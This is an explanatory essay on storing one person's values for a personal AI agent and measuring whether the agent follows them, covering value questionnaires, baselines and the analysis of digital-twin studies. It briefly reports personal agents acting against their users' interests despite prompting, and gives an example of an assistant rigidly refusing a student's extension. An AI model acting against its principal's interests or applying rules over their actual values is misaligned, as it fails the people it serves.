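# Data for Representing One Person's Values and for Testing Whether an AI Agent Is Aligned to Them

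## What representing one person's values means

A personal agent is an AI system that advises, decides or acts on behalf of one identified person. It needs a stored description of what that person considers important, called a value representation. This can be a set of scores, a text, an interview transcript or learned parameters. A value profile is a compact value representation, either a list of scores or a short written description. Anyone who builds a personal agent has to decide which data to collect about the person and how to check that the agent follows that person's values rather than those of people in general.

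An engineer has two job offers. One pays 40% more but is in another city, and the other is a short drive from her father, who is ill. Her AI agent runs her job search and must accept one offer before a deadline that falls while nobody can reach her. Suppose most people would choose the job near the parent. She would choose the higher-paying job because her father's care is expensive, she wants to pay for it, and he has told her more than once not to arrange her life around him. An agent that has learned only what people generally answer will accept the wrong job for her. The same agent would choose correctly for a colleague who would rather stay near his parent, although it knows no more about him than about her, so it would pass a test that included only him.

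### Why the question has become practical

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already let users connect agents to their inboxes, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories, and users delegate decisions ranging from travel bookings to insurance, according to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of economic decisions by personal agents. The study gave agents a user's inbox and a searchable database and had them rank options. It found that an agent can become misaligned even when prompted to act in the user's best interest.

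*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a September 2025 essay by Seb Krier, gave such agents a much larger role. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. Krier's "personal advocate" would reduce both by negotiating with other people's agents over noise, traffic or a new building on the street. It would act as a fiduciary, with a duty to put its user's interests first. It would represent preferences as specific as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or sharing a car if that added less than ten minutes to the commute. For Krier, "the hardest part" is how to build an agent that is mostly aligned to its user and how to produce evidence that it is.

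Krier does not think the question needs a perfect answer, because users will abandon agents that serve them badly. But users can only do that if they can tell when an agent is serving them badly. A person whose agent settles many small bargains in the background will look at few of them, so competition between providers depends on the evidence Krier asks for.

In the June post *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Daniel Sosebee (2026) took up Krier's question and judged the problem largely unsolved. He prefers the term "values profile" to Krier's "cognitive profile" because the profile is meant to represent the user's values. He describes two ways to personalise an agent, which are to put value-related information in the model's context or to train the model on data about the person. Either way, someone must also keep the agent aligned with the person over time. The idea has attracted research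 funding. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that continuously align to people's preferences. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which attendees of a village event get agents that propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

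### Values, preferences and their neighbours

Obadia writes about preferences and Sosebee about values, which are different. A value is something, such as honesty or security, that a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. A preference is a ranking of particular options in a particular situation, such as one job over another, and may or may not express a value.

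*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values, in which values form a system of relative priorities. Most people approve of both achievement and family, so a record of what they approve of barely distinguishes them. They differ in which one they put first when the two conflict.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that the literature used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It proposes that values are the most general, that they give rise to goals in a given context, and that preferences rank the options in light of both. The engineer values her family, her goal is to pay for a good nurse, and she prefers the job in the city. Someone with the same value might aim to visit every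 evening and prefer the other job. The paper adds that a person who audits a goal will not necessarily see which values led to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems can give the same advice based on different values, and that one value may justify competing decisions. If an agent picks the city job because it assumes the engineer is ambitious, it makes the same choice she did but for a reason she didn't have, and it will probably choose wrongly the next time she has a decision to make.

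Three other things can pass for values in the data:

- An attitude is a judgement of one particular thing, such as her dislike of a certain employer.
- A personality trait describes how a person tends to behave or feel. She may be anxious without thinking anxiety important.
- A social norm is what a group expects of its members. In her family daughters look after their parents, and she may comply while resenting it.

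These are not independent of values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes values as shaping attitudes, routines and norms from the background, and behaviour as shaping values in return. This makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. If the engineer has visited her father every weekend for two years, her calendar shows the visits but not whether she went out of devotion, habit or fear of an aunt's disapproval.

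### What alignment researchers have measured

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have mostly collected people's preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how alignment papers treat the idea of value. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback, three of them about language models. They then gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these and kept the 94 that made values a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

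Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Typically, a model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the better one. About 91% of the papers did not name a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The sample is biased towards this result because all four seed papers belong to a line of work that compares a system's outputs, and papers that cite them will often use the same method. The annotation is also less reliable than the headline figure suggests. The paper reports overall agreement between annotators of about 85%, but the fifteen rows of its agreement table average about 70%. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether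 it defines values at all, so the 82% figure is the more reliable of the two. Hegemann and colleagues point out that both figures describe the sample and not every approach in the field, since some evaluations do state their moral criteria. Still, it would take a great deal of annotation error to bring either figure below half.

Most of the field's usual methods of collecting data therefore suit a purpose other than building a personal agent. For example, the engineer's choice between two drafts of a cover letter is a valid preference, but it provides almost no information about her father.

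### Stated, chosen, or endorsed on reflection

A researcher who defines values must still decide which version of a person's priorities the data should capture. The engineer says that family comes first, but for ten years she has chosen work over visits. If she spent a week considering the care bills and her father's prognosis, she might reach a conclusion that matches neither what she says nor what she has done.

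**Stated priorities.** *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses what people report about themselves. Its system takes a value profile from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of someone else and rate how much they resemble that person. The system then estimates which values a query touches and uses them to steer the response. The stated aim is for the response to reflect the priorities in the profile, not to predict the user's choices. A questionnaire works before the agent has seen the person do anything, and it lets people describe themselves. However, McKinlay and colleagues collect evidence that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples and cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover the situations that will come up.

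**Chosen priorities.** Economists' theory of revealed preference holds that an observer can infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Smart and colleagues trace that assumption into the standard methods of training on human feedback. Krier relies on Friedrich Hayek's related argument that much of what matters to people is practical, local knowledge that shows only when they act. Choices can therefore reveal priorities that nobody has put into words. But they also mislead, because people accept short-term compromises while holding on to their core values, as Tzeng and Dignum note.

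Hegemann and colleagues describe an assistant that handles a teacher's correspondence. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher has declined such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses and cites the rules. But the teacher would have granted this one, because they put care for the student above consistency when an emergency is this serious. The assistant had the precedents but not the value that determines when they no longer apply. Data for this target must therefore include the circumstances of each choice and the options the person turned down, since accepting a job reveals very little about someone's values if it was the only one on offer.

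Representing a person's values can mean representing the **priorities they would endorse on reflection**. In the best-known version of this idea, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Iason Gabriel and colleagues asked in 2024 whether an assistant should follow an individual user's instructions when they would harm the user or rest on a factual mistake. Moore and Gottlieb present the proposal and the question together in *Alignment*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an assistant which maximises expressed wants will reinforce momentary impulses, even ones that the user would later reject. It also warns that an assistant which guesses at "true" values without constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto the user. It suggests that the agent ask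 the user. If she mentions healthy living, for example, the agent can ask whether she means joy in physical activity or better blood results.

This target's weakness is that nobody has a record of the better-informed self. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls Yudkowsky's definition "somewhat hand-wavy" and the extrapolation loosely defined, a criticism that applies to one person as much as to humanity. The nearest available data come from giving the person the relevant facts and some time, then asking again. Values also shift with experience, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personal assistant may influence them.

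The arguments above don't establish which target is right for every agent, but researchers have to state which one they are using. If they build an agent from the engineer's questionnaire and test it against her job choices, they can't tell whether a wrong prediction means that the agent used her answers badly or that her answers never matched her conduct.

### One person, a group or everyone

*Scopes of Alignment* (2025) describes how model providers train their systems towards a single set of values for all contexts. But morality can be highly personal. Two common remedies are to adjust the system to a population or demographic group, or to adjust it to an individual.

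Suppose that 70% of adults, and 80% of women the engineer's age, would take the job near the parent, but she would take the other one. An agent that always picks the nearer job is right for 70% of adults and always wrong for her. An agent built to reproduce the spread of opinion picks the nearer job in seven runs out of ten, which matches the survey exactly but makes her choice in only three. If its builders also tell it her age and sex, it represents her group more accurately but makes her choice in only two runs out of ten.

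The OpinionQA benchmark compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of answers in surveys of demographic groups. Hegemann and colleagues object that a match at the group level does not establish how an individual user experiences the system's alignment with their own values. Group data still provide the best first guess about a stranger. But alignment to an individual requires that when the agent answers the same question for two different people, its answers differ in the same way as their own.

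Not every personalised agent meets that condition. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* reports that most existing methods use assigned personas, preferences for one task, demonstrations of behaviour or adjustments of style. An agent may write emails in exactly the engineer's tone but use them to accept a job that conflicts with the engineer's values.

### Terms for judging the data and the agent

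| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of a person's values and situations on which a data source gives information | Her work email is full of deadlines and hardly mentions her father |
| Reliability | How far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it on the same person | She ranks family above achievement in March and again in April |
| Validity | How far a measurement captures what its users claim it captures | People with high "family" scores do give up time or money for relatives |
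| Held-out answer | An answer or decision by the person that the system never saw and must predict | Researchers ask her about a third job offer and keep her reply from the agent |
| Baseline | A simple prediction that a system must beat before anyone credits it with knowledge of the person | "Takes the job near the parent", for everybody |

A source can do well on one of these and badly on another. The engineer might give the same answers to a questionnaire every month because she remembers what a good daughter is supposed to say. Her scores would then be reliable but have poor validity as a measure of her priorities. Validity also depends on how a score is used. Hegemann and colleagues argue that researchers who interpret a score as a measure of alignment need to state explicitly what they are measuring and provide evidence that supports the interpretation, and this applies to records of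 behaviour as much as to self-reports.

Held-out answers guard against an agent that merely repeats what it has stored, but not against one that predicts the majority answer. The last row of the table therefore shows the average baseline, which makes the same prediction for everyone, usually the mean or the most common answer. With the invented figures above, it gets 70% of adults right without data on any of them. If an agent also scores 70%, the total doesn't show whether it has learned a good deal about some people and misjudged others or has learned only the majority answer.

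## How to tell a person's answers from the average

Researchers split each answer into parts and check which parts the agent predicts, to find out how much of its score comes from knowing the person and how much from predicting what most people say.

### The four parts of an answer

Suppose a researcher asks many people, including the engineer, to rate from 0 to 100 how important each of three things is to them. The numbers in the table are invented.

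| | Providing for family | Relatives' approval | Doing well at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean (everyone's average) | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Her answer | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Her deviation from the item mean | +20 | −10 | +20 |
| Her average deviation | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Remainder | +10 | −20 | +10 |

An item is a single question, and the item mean is the average answer to it. The engineer's deviation on an item is her answer minus the item mean. Her three deviations average +10, so she generally gives higher ratings than other people do. Subtracting that average from each deviation leaves +10, −20 and +10. By this measure, she puts unusual weight on providing for her family and on her work, and unusually little on what her relatives think.

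Each answer is therefore a sum of four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is the stable part of someone's average deviation. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of their remaining deviation on a particular question. Noise is whatever would change if the person answered again, such as the effect of a bad mood or a careless click.

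For values, the person-by-item signal matters more than the person signal, because values are relative priorities and adding 10 points to every answer leaves their order unchanged. A high person signal may only mean that someone tends to use the upper end of the scale.

Suppose three agents predict her answers, and accuracy is 100 minus the average distance between prediction and answer. The first agent predicts the item means and is off by 20, 10 and 20 points, so its accuracy is about 83. It would make the same predictions for her colleague. The second adds her general tendency to the item means and predicts 70, 50 and 60. Its accuracy is about 87, although its prediction about her relatives' approval is worse than the item mean. The third predicts 72, 24 and 66 and is off by 8, 6 and 4 points, so its accuracy is 94. Only 11 of those 94 points come from knowing anything about her.

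### Separating signal from noise

Researchers cannot tell from one set of answers how much of the −20 remainder will last. The engineer may never have cared much about her relatives' approval, or she may have argued with her aunt that morning. If the argument caused the remainder, no agent could have predicted her answer from her values. Researchers therefore need to ask the same people the same questions again.

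Call a person's deviations on the two occasions d₁ and d₂. Each consists of the same stable signal s plus fresh noise e. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the signal and to the noise on the other occasion, the two deviations have only s in common. Across many people and questions, the correlation between d₁ and d₂ is then

r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This ratio is the stable share of the variance in deviations. It is also the retest ceiling, because even an agent with perfect knowledge of s could explain no more than that share.

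*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the data needed for this calculation. It surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four waves, taking an average of 2.42 hours per person. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included scales for individualism, environmental values and the importance of achievement versus closeness to others. The fourth wave repeated 88 questions from the earlier waves.

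*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applied the decomposition to 49 of the repeated items, which participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. The two sets of deviations correlated at 0.612, so stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in deviations and noise made up the other 38.8%. Person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and person signal for only 6.4. Most of the difference between a person's answers and the average therefore depends on the particular question.

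Those percentages do not carry over directly to values, because the 49 items come from classic experiments on judgement and decision-making, including a set of questions about public policy. The value scales were part of the participants' descriptions, not the test. Four weeks is also short enough for some people to remember their answers and repeat them, which counts as stability. To measure a retest ceiling for value questions, a developer has to ask the same people the same value questions twice.

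### What language models recover

Ahn and colleagues use a score called **de-meaned R²**, which gives no credit for predicting the item mean. They subtract each item's human mean from both the person's answer and the prediction, correlate the two sets of deviations across all person-question pairs, and square the result. In the example, the predictions 72, 24 and 66 become +12, −16 and +16, which closely follow her actual deviations of +20, −10 and +20. The average baseline's predictions all become zero, so they explain none of her deviations.

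De-meaned R² ignores the size of the predicted deviations. An agent that predicts 100, 20 and 90 has doubled each of her deviations, so its de-meaned R² is 100%. But it misses her answers by 20, 10 and 20 points, the same distances as the average baseline. A test should therefore report accuracy alongside de-meaned R².

Ahn and colleagues computed both for simulations that other researchers had built from four public datasets. One was Twin-2K-500. Another came from 19 new studies that Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran on people from the Twin-2K-500 sample for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The other two were the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The average baseline predicted each answer as the mean of other participants' answers to the same item.

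| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Average baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, four attitude items | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, 40 held-out studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy formulas differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row the average baseline is more accurate than the model. The baseline had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions, but it had no information about the person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 earlier empirical papers that use language models to stand in for people. Six of those compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported an average baseline.

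A de-meaned R² of 4.4% is so small that it might be an artefact. To check, the researchers ran a **reassignment test** on the mega-study. They gave each participant the predictions the model made for someone else in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times with different pairings. De-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%, so the model's original predictions captured something about the individuals, though not much.

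In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about a third of the person signal and about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and noise in that answer kept it from recovering the rest. The model's shortfall is therefore not mainly due to people being unpredictable.

The model did much better on policy questions than on others. The person-by-item signal it recovered was 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten items about participants' own support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 items outside the policy task. People's answers to those 29 items had nearly as much stable person-by-item signal (49.7% of the variance, against 55.7%). The descriptions of participants included their party and ideology, which bear directly on policy. The ANES results are similarly uneven. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation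 between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism, the closest of the four items to a value. The patriotism result is weak evidence because it comes from one item and an old model, but a developer who tested an agent mainly on politics would overestimate its performance.

### Why the average is hard to beat

Psychologists met this problem seventy years ago, with human judges in place of models. To measure empathy, they asked one person to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, and counted how closely the two sets of answers matched. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that he turned into a journal article the next year, showed that this single score mixes four components:

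- **Elevation** compares the overall level of the judge's predictions with the overall level of people's answers.
- **Differential elevation** concerns whether the judge can tell who gives higher answers in general. It corresponds to the person signal.
- **Stereotype accuracy** concerns whether the judge knows which items get high answers and which get low ones, and so corresponds to the differences between item means.
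- **Differential accuracy** concerns how each person departs from the item mean on a particular item, once the judge has allowed for that person's general level. It corresponds to the person-by-item signal.

A judge can therefore appear empathetic by using the same part of the scale as most people. A judge can also seem to understand a stranger well if the stranger's answers are typical. Cronbach's critique nearly ended research on accuracy in judging personality for a time. When psychologists returned to it, they separated normative accuracy, which is agreement with the average person's profile, from distinctive accuracy, which is agreement with the ways one person differs from that profile. An agent that predicts only what most people would say has normative accuracy but no distinctive accuracy.

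Cronbach's algebra also explains how a model can have real information about individuals and still lose to the average. Let σₓ be the spread of people's actual deviations on an item and σᵧ the spread of the predicted ones, and let r be the correlation between the two. The average squared error on these deviations is

error = σᵧ² + σₓ² − 2rσᵧσₓ

The average baseline predicts the same answer for everyone, so the standard deviation of its predictions across people, σᵧ, is zero and its error is σₓ², the variance of people's actual answers. Predictions that differ between people have a lower error only if σᵧ is less than 2rσₓ, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. The error is smallest when σᵧ equals rσₓ, so if the correlation is 0.2, the best predictions have a fifth of the standard deviation of the actual answers.

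GPT-4.1 fails this condition in the mega-study. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between people's answers and the model's predictions at its most deterministic setting, so the predictions needed to vary less than 0.46 times as much as the answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, they varied 0.63 times as much on the typical item. Putting these figures into the formula gives a squared error about 10% larger than the average baseline's. The calculation is rough, because it combines a mean with a median and the published accuracy scores use absolute error. The model's average prediction for an item also missed the human average by 8.6 points out of 100, which is a separate source of error.

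Peng and colleagues treat the narrow spread of the predictions as a distortion. The simulations varied less than the people did in 154 of their 164 outcomes. This is a fault if the aim is to reproduce a population, because the researcher then wants as many extreme answers as real people give. But for predicting individuals at this level of correlation, the spread should have been even narrower.

Cronbach advised judges with poor information to "treat people as if they were very nearly alike". He cited a finding by the psychologist N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. This advice would minimise a personal agent's error over many users, but it would send the engineer to the job near her father. Unlike Cronbach's judges, who had to make a prediction, an agent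 with weak evidence about its user can often ask her.

### Two verdicts on the same participants

The choice of score has led to opposite conclusions about simulations of the same people. Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the text of each participant's earlier answers and asked it to predict the held-out answers, grouped into 17 tasks. For questions with two options, accuracy was the share of matching answers. For numerical questions, it was 1 minus the distance between prediction and answer as a fraction of the scale's range. The model's accuracy was 71.7%. When participants answered again in the fourth wave, they matched their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The model reached about 88% of this retest accuracy, which the researchers considered encouraging.

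That ratio looks less impressive when compared with the baselines. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of retest accuracy. Toubia and colleagues did not report an average baseline, so Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and added one that predicts the mean answer to each item. It reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, and the model reached 89.0%.

Retest accuracy is not a true upper limit either, because an agent that predicted the stable part of a person's answers exactly could score above 81.7%. Its score would be lowered only by noise in the answer it was predicting, while retest accuracy is lowered by noise in both of the person's answers. Dividing by retest accuracy therefore makes a simulation look closer to the limit than it is.

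Peng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Twin-2K-500, invited its participants back for new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The team also varied how much information the model received about each participant.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Average correlation across people |
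|---|---|---|
| Full records | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748 when it had a person's full record of over 500 answers, and 0.734 when it had no information about the person. The small advantage of full records over 14 demographic facts could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The accuracy with full records was still no worse than the figure that had looked encouraging in the earlier study. The team concluded that the simulations fell well short of what their promoters claim.

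Full records did raise the correlations, from 0.145 to 0.197. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. With only demographics, the model predicts 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. With full records, it predicts 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. For the real outcome that the example illustrates, full records raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

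All these correlations are calculated across people. For each question, they measure whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. A model that predicts the same answer for everyone cannot do well on this measure. (The model without personal information got 0.080 rather than zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) The alternative is to correlate one person's predicted and actual answers across questions. The average baseline does very well on that measure. In the invented example, the item means of 60, 40 and 50 correlate at 0.94 with the engineer's answers of 80, 30 and 70, because relatives' approval is lowest in both sets.

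The same thing happens in real data. Ahn and colleagues correlated predictions with answers across questions for 1,567 mega-study participants. The average correlation was 0.415 when the prediction was each question's mean answer, and 0.350 when GPT-4.1 made the predictions. A Stanford study that built agents from two-hour interviews also computed its correlations across questions, so Peng and colleagues point out that its much higher figures are not comparable with theirs.

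Someone testing an agent for a single user can't correlate across people. They can still subtract the average answer to each question from both the user's answer and the agent's prediction, then correlate the differences across questions. The agent then gets no credit for knowing that most people put approval last.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

An agent may recover little of the person-by-item signal because it never received the relevant facts or because it used them poorly. A low score alone doesn't show which, so the developer can't tell from it whether to collect better data or improve how the agent uses the data it has.

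In the mega-study, giving the model more information about the person raised de-meaned R² from 0.10% with no personal information to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with full records. Switching models did not help. With full records, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default setting. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily predict individuals better, though these are not the newest models and later ones could score differently with the same records.

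The best evidence that the language models make poor use of information is that a much simpler method predicted people's deviations better. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns, to the records that the descriptions came from. They used some participants' data to estimate how, say, a personality score relates to answers on a given item, and then predicted the deviations of other participants. The regression's de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores.

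The comparison was not equal, and the researchers do not present it as equal. The regression had other people's answers to the target question, which the language model lacked. Still, the result shows that the records contained more information about these individuals than the models extracted. The regression also fell far short of the 61.2% ceiling in Twin-2K-500. The rest of the stable signal may be missing from the records, or it may be there in a form that a linear formula cannot capture.

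Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the person-by-item signal that the model recovered in both available before-and-after comparisons. The signal fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the variance in deviations in the mega-study, and from 5.67% to 0.52% in Twin-2K-500. In the mega-study, the typical ratio of the predictions' spread to that of people's answers rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A researcher who looked only at spread would have thought the model much improved, even though it had become worse at predicting who would give which answer.

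SocSci210 also shows that fine-tuning can mislead when a model is tested on the studies used in its training. One version of its model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on those studies but 0.73% on studies it had never seen, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%. Testing a personal agent on the kinds of decision its training data already covered would be the equivalent mistake.

One comparison tested two fine-tuned models and the other tested a single family, so these results do not show that fine-tuning must fail. The mega-study's participants answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed the same 61.2% stable share as in Twin-2K-500. Under that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If the true stable share in the mega-study were only 30%, the same predictions would have recovered about 26%. The comparison with the average baseline does not depend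 on this assumption.

### When nobody knows the average

The item mean is available only when other people have answered the same question. Mumin Jia and colleagues left majority-answer baselines out of their evaluation of simulated survey participants because such baselines need the held-out human answers. Ahn and colleagues reply that a researcher running a test usually has those answers, so the comparison is fair as a test even if no agent could use the item mean in practice. That works for surveys, but not for the engineer's choice between two job offers, because nobody has asked a large sample of people to make that choice with her salary and her father's diagnosis.

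For new situations, a test needs a second baseline in which the same model answers the same question with no information about the person. In the mega-study, this baseline scored 0.734, and comparing it with the model given the full records showed how little those records added. Any developer can run this baseline because it needs no other participants.

However, beating the generic model is weaker evidence than beating the item mean, because a model's estimate of the average person's answer can be badly wrong. Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the simulations did, even when the model had participants' full records. If personal data only led the model to predict more wariness of vaccines in general, its accuracy would rise for nearly everyone,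 even though it had learned nothing that distinguishes one user from another. A further check is to give the model only the person's demographics. In the mega-study, demographics alone accounted for most of the gain over the generic model.

The reassignment test deals with this problem more directly, and a developer can adapt it to situations that have no item mean. The developer runs the engineer's agent on the engineer's value profile and then on her colleague's, with the same question and model. If the agent picks the city job both times, its choice matches hers but provides no evidence that her profile affected it. If it picks the city job on her profile and the nearer one on his, and each of them would have made that choice, then the profiles are changing the agent's choice correctly. One such pair could still be luck, so the developer needs many decisions on which the users disagree.

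## Value questionnaires and surveys

A developer who wants to run one person's agent on another person's value profile can get profiles most quickly with a questionnaire. Many value questionnaires are based on Shalom Schwartz's theory, the most commonly used model of values according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures.

### Nineteen values in a circle

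Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) expanded them to 19. Each value expresses a motive, and the theory arranges the values in a circle according to how compatible their motives are. Achievement and hedonism are close because both serve a person's own gratification. Self-direction and tradition are far apart because acting on one often means giving up some of the other.

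Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, tested the theory on 9,590 people in China and found that the circle broadly held, although some values sat in different places. They sort the 19 values into four groups:

| Group | Values in it | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, tolerance, protecting nature, humility | Self-enhancement |
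| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, face (protecting one's public image) | Openness to change |

Because the circle is continuous, the borders between groups are partly conventional. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* counts face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation. A developer who stores only the four group scores should therefore record which values went into each.

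### From 57 answers to a profile

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a fictitious person of the respondent's gender, for example "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz's earlier survey asked people to rate named values directly, and critics worried that it was hard to understand and that it encouraged people to present themselves favorably.

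To score a value, researchers average its three answers and subtract the respondent's mean answer across all 57 items. Suppose the engineer answers 6, 5 and 6 on caring, an average of 5.67, and her overall mean is 4.67. Her centred score is +1.0. Her colleague, a more reserved respondent, answers 5, 4 and 5, and his overall mean is 3.67. His centred score is also +1.0, because both rate caring one point above their own overall mean.

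Centring removes the person's general tendency to rate values high or low and leaves their relative priorities. *Parent-child proximity and personality*, which relates values to how far people move from their parents, describes centring as standard procedure. But because the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, they cannot distinguish someone who cares deeply about everything from someone who cares little about anything.

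Centring does not remove the item means, so a developer still has to subtract the average profile to find what is distinctive about a person. Wang and colleagues' participants, for example, gave the highest priority to societal security and the lowest to dominance and resources. If the average person's centred score for caring were +0.9, the engineer's +1.0 would hardly distinguish her from other people.

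### How far to trust the scores

Researchers usually report the questionnaire's reliability as **Cronbach's alpha**, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the items for one value correlate more strongly. In Wang and colleagues' sample, alpha ranged from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for protecting nature, with a mean of 0.69. For the four groups of values, which combine many more items, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) used data from 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, and two more in most.

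These figures are good enough for comparing populations, but they leave a lot of error in one person's profile. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, the typical error in a score is

error = SD × √(1 − alpha)

where SD is the standard deviation of the score across people. At an alpha of 0.69, the error is 0.56 standard deviations. The difference between two such scores has an error of about 0.79, so two values half a standard deviation apart in the engineer's profile could easily be in the wrong order. For a group score with an alpha of 0.87, the error falls to 0.36. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that single values would need about nine items each to reach the same reliability, or 171 items in all. That is a rough guide, since alpha describes scores before centring and a broad value measured with three items will naturally have a modest alpha.

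Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether the engineer would give the same answers next month. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples measured at least twice and reports "moderate to high" rank-order stability, even through major life transitions. Rank-order stability means people who scored higher than others on a value still do so later. It doesn't establish that one person's ordering of all 19 values repeats over a few weeks, which a retest ceiling for a personal agent requires.

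The evidence on behaviour also concerns differences between people. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) was designed to compare seven value models using data from 271 university students. It excluded four because their measures were too unreliable, which left the questionnaire and two others. Of these three, the questionnaire was the strongest predictor of prosocial behaviour, pro-environmental behaviour and mental health, but it may still predict any one student's behaviour poorly.

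Dishonest or flattering answers are harder to correct than a general habit of agreeing. Suppose the engineer raises each of her three caring answers by one point because that is what a good daughter would say. Her overall mean rises by 3/57, or about 0.05. Her centred caring score still rises by 0.95 and each of her other centred scores falls by 0.05, so centring removes almost none of the distortion. Wang and colleagues discarded questionnaires that failed lie-detection items, which can catch careless or blatantly false answers. However, their school pupils filled in the questionnaire in class, where teachers handed out the forms, and a pupil who wants to look good can do so without failing those items.

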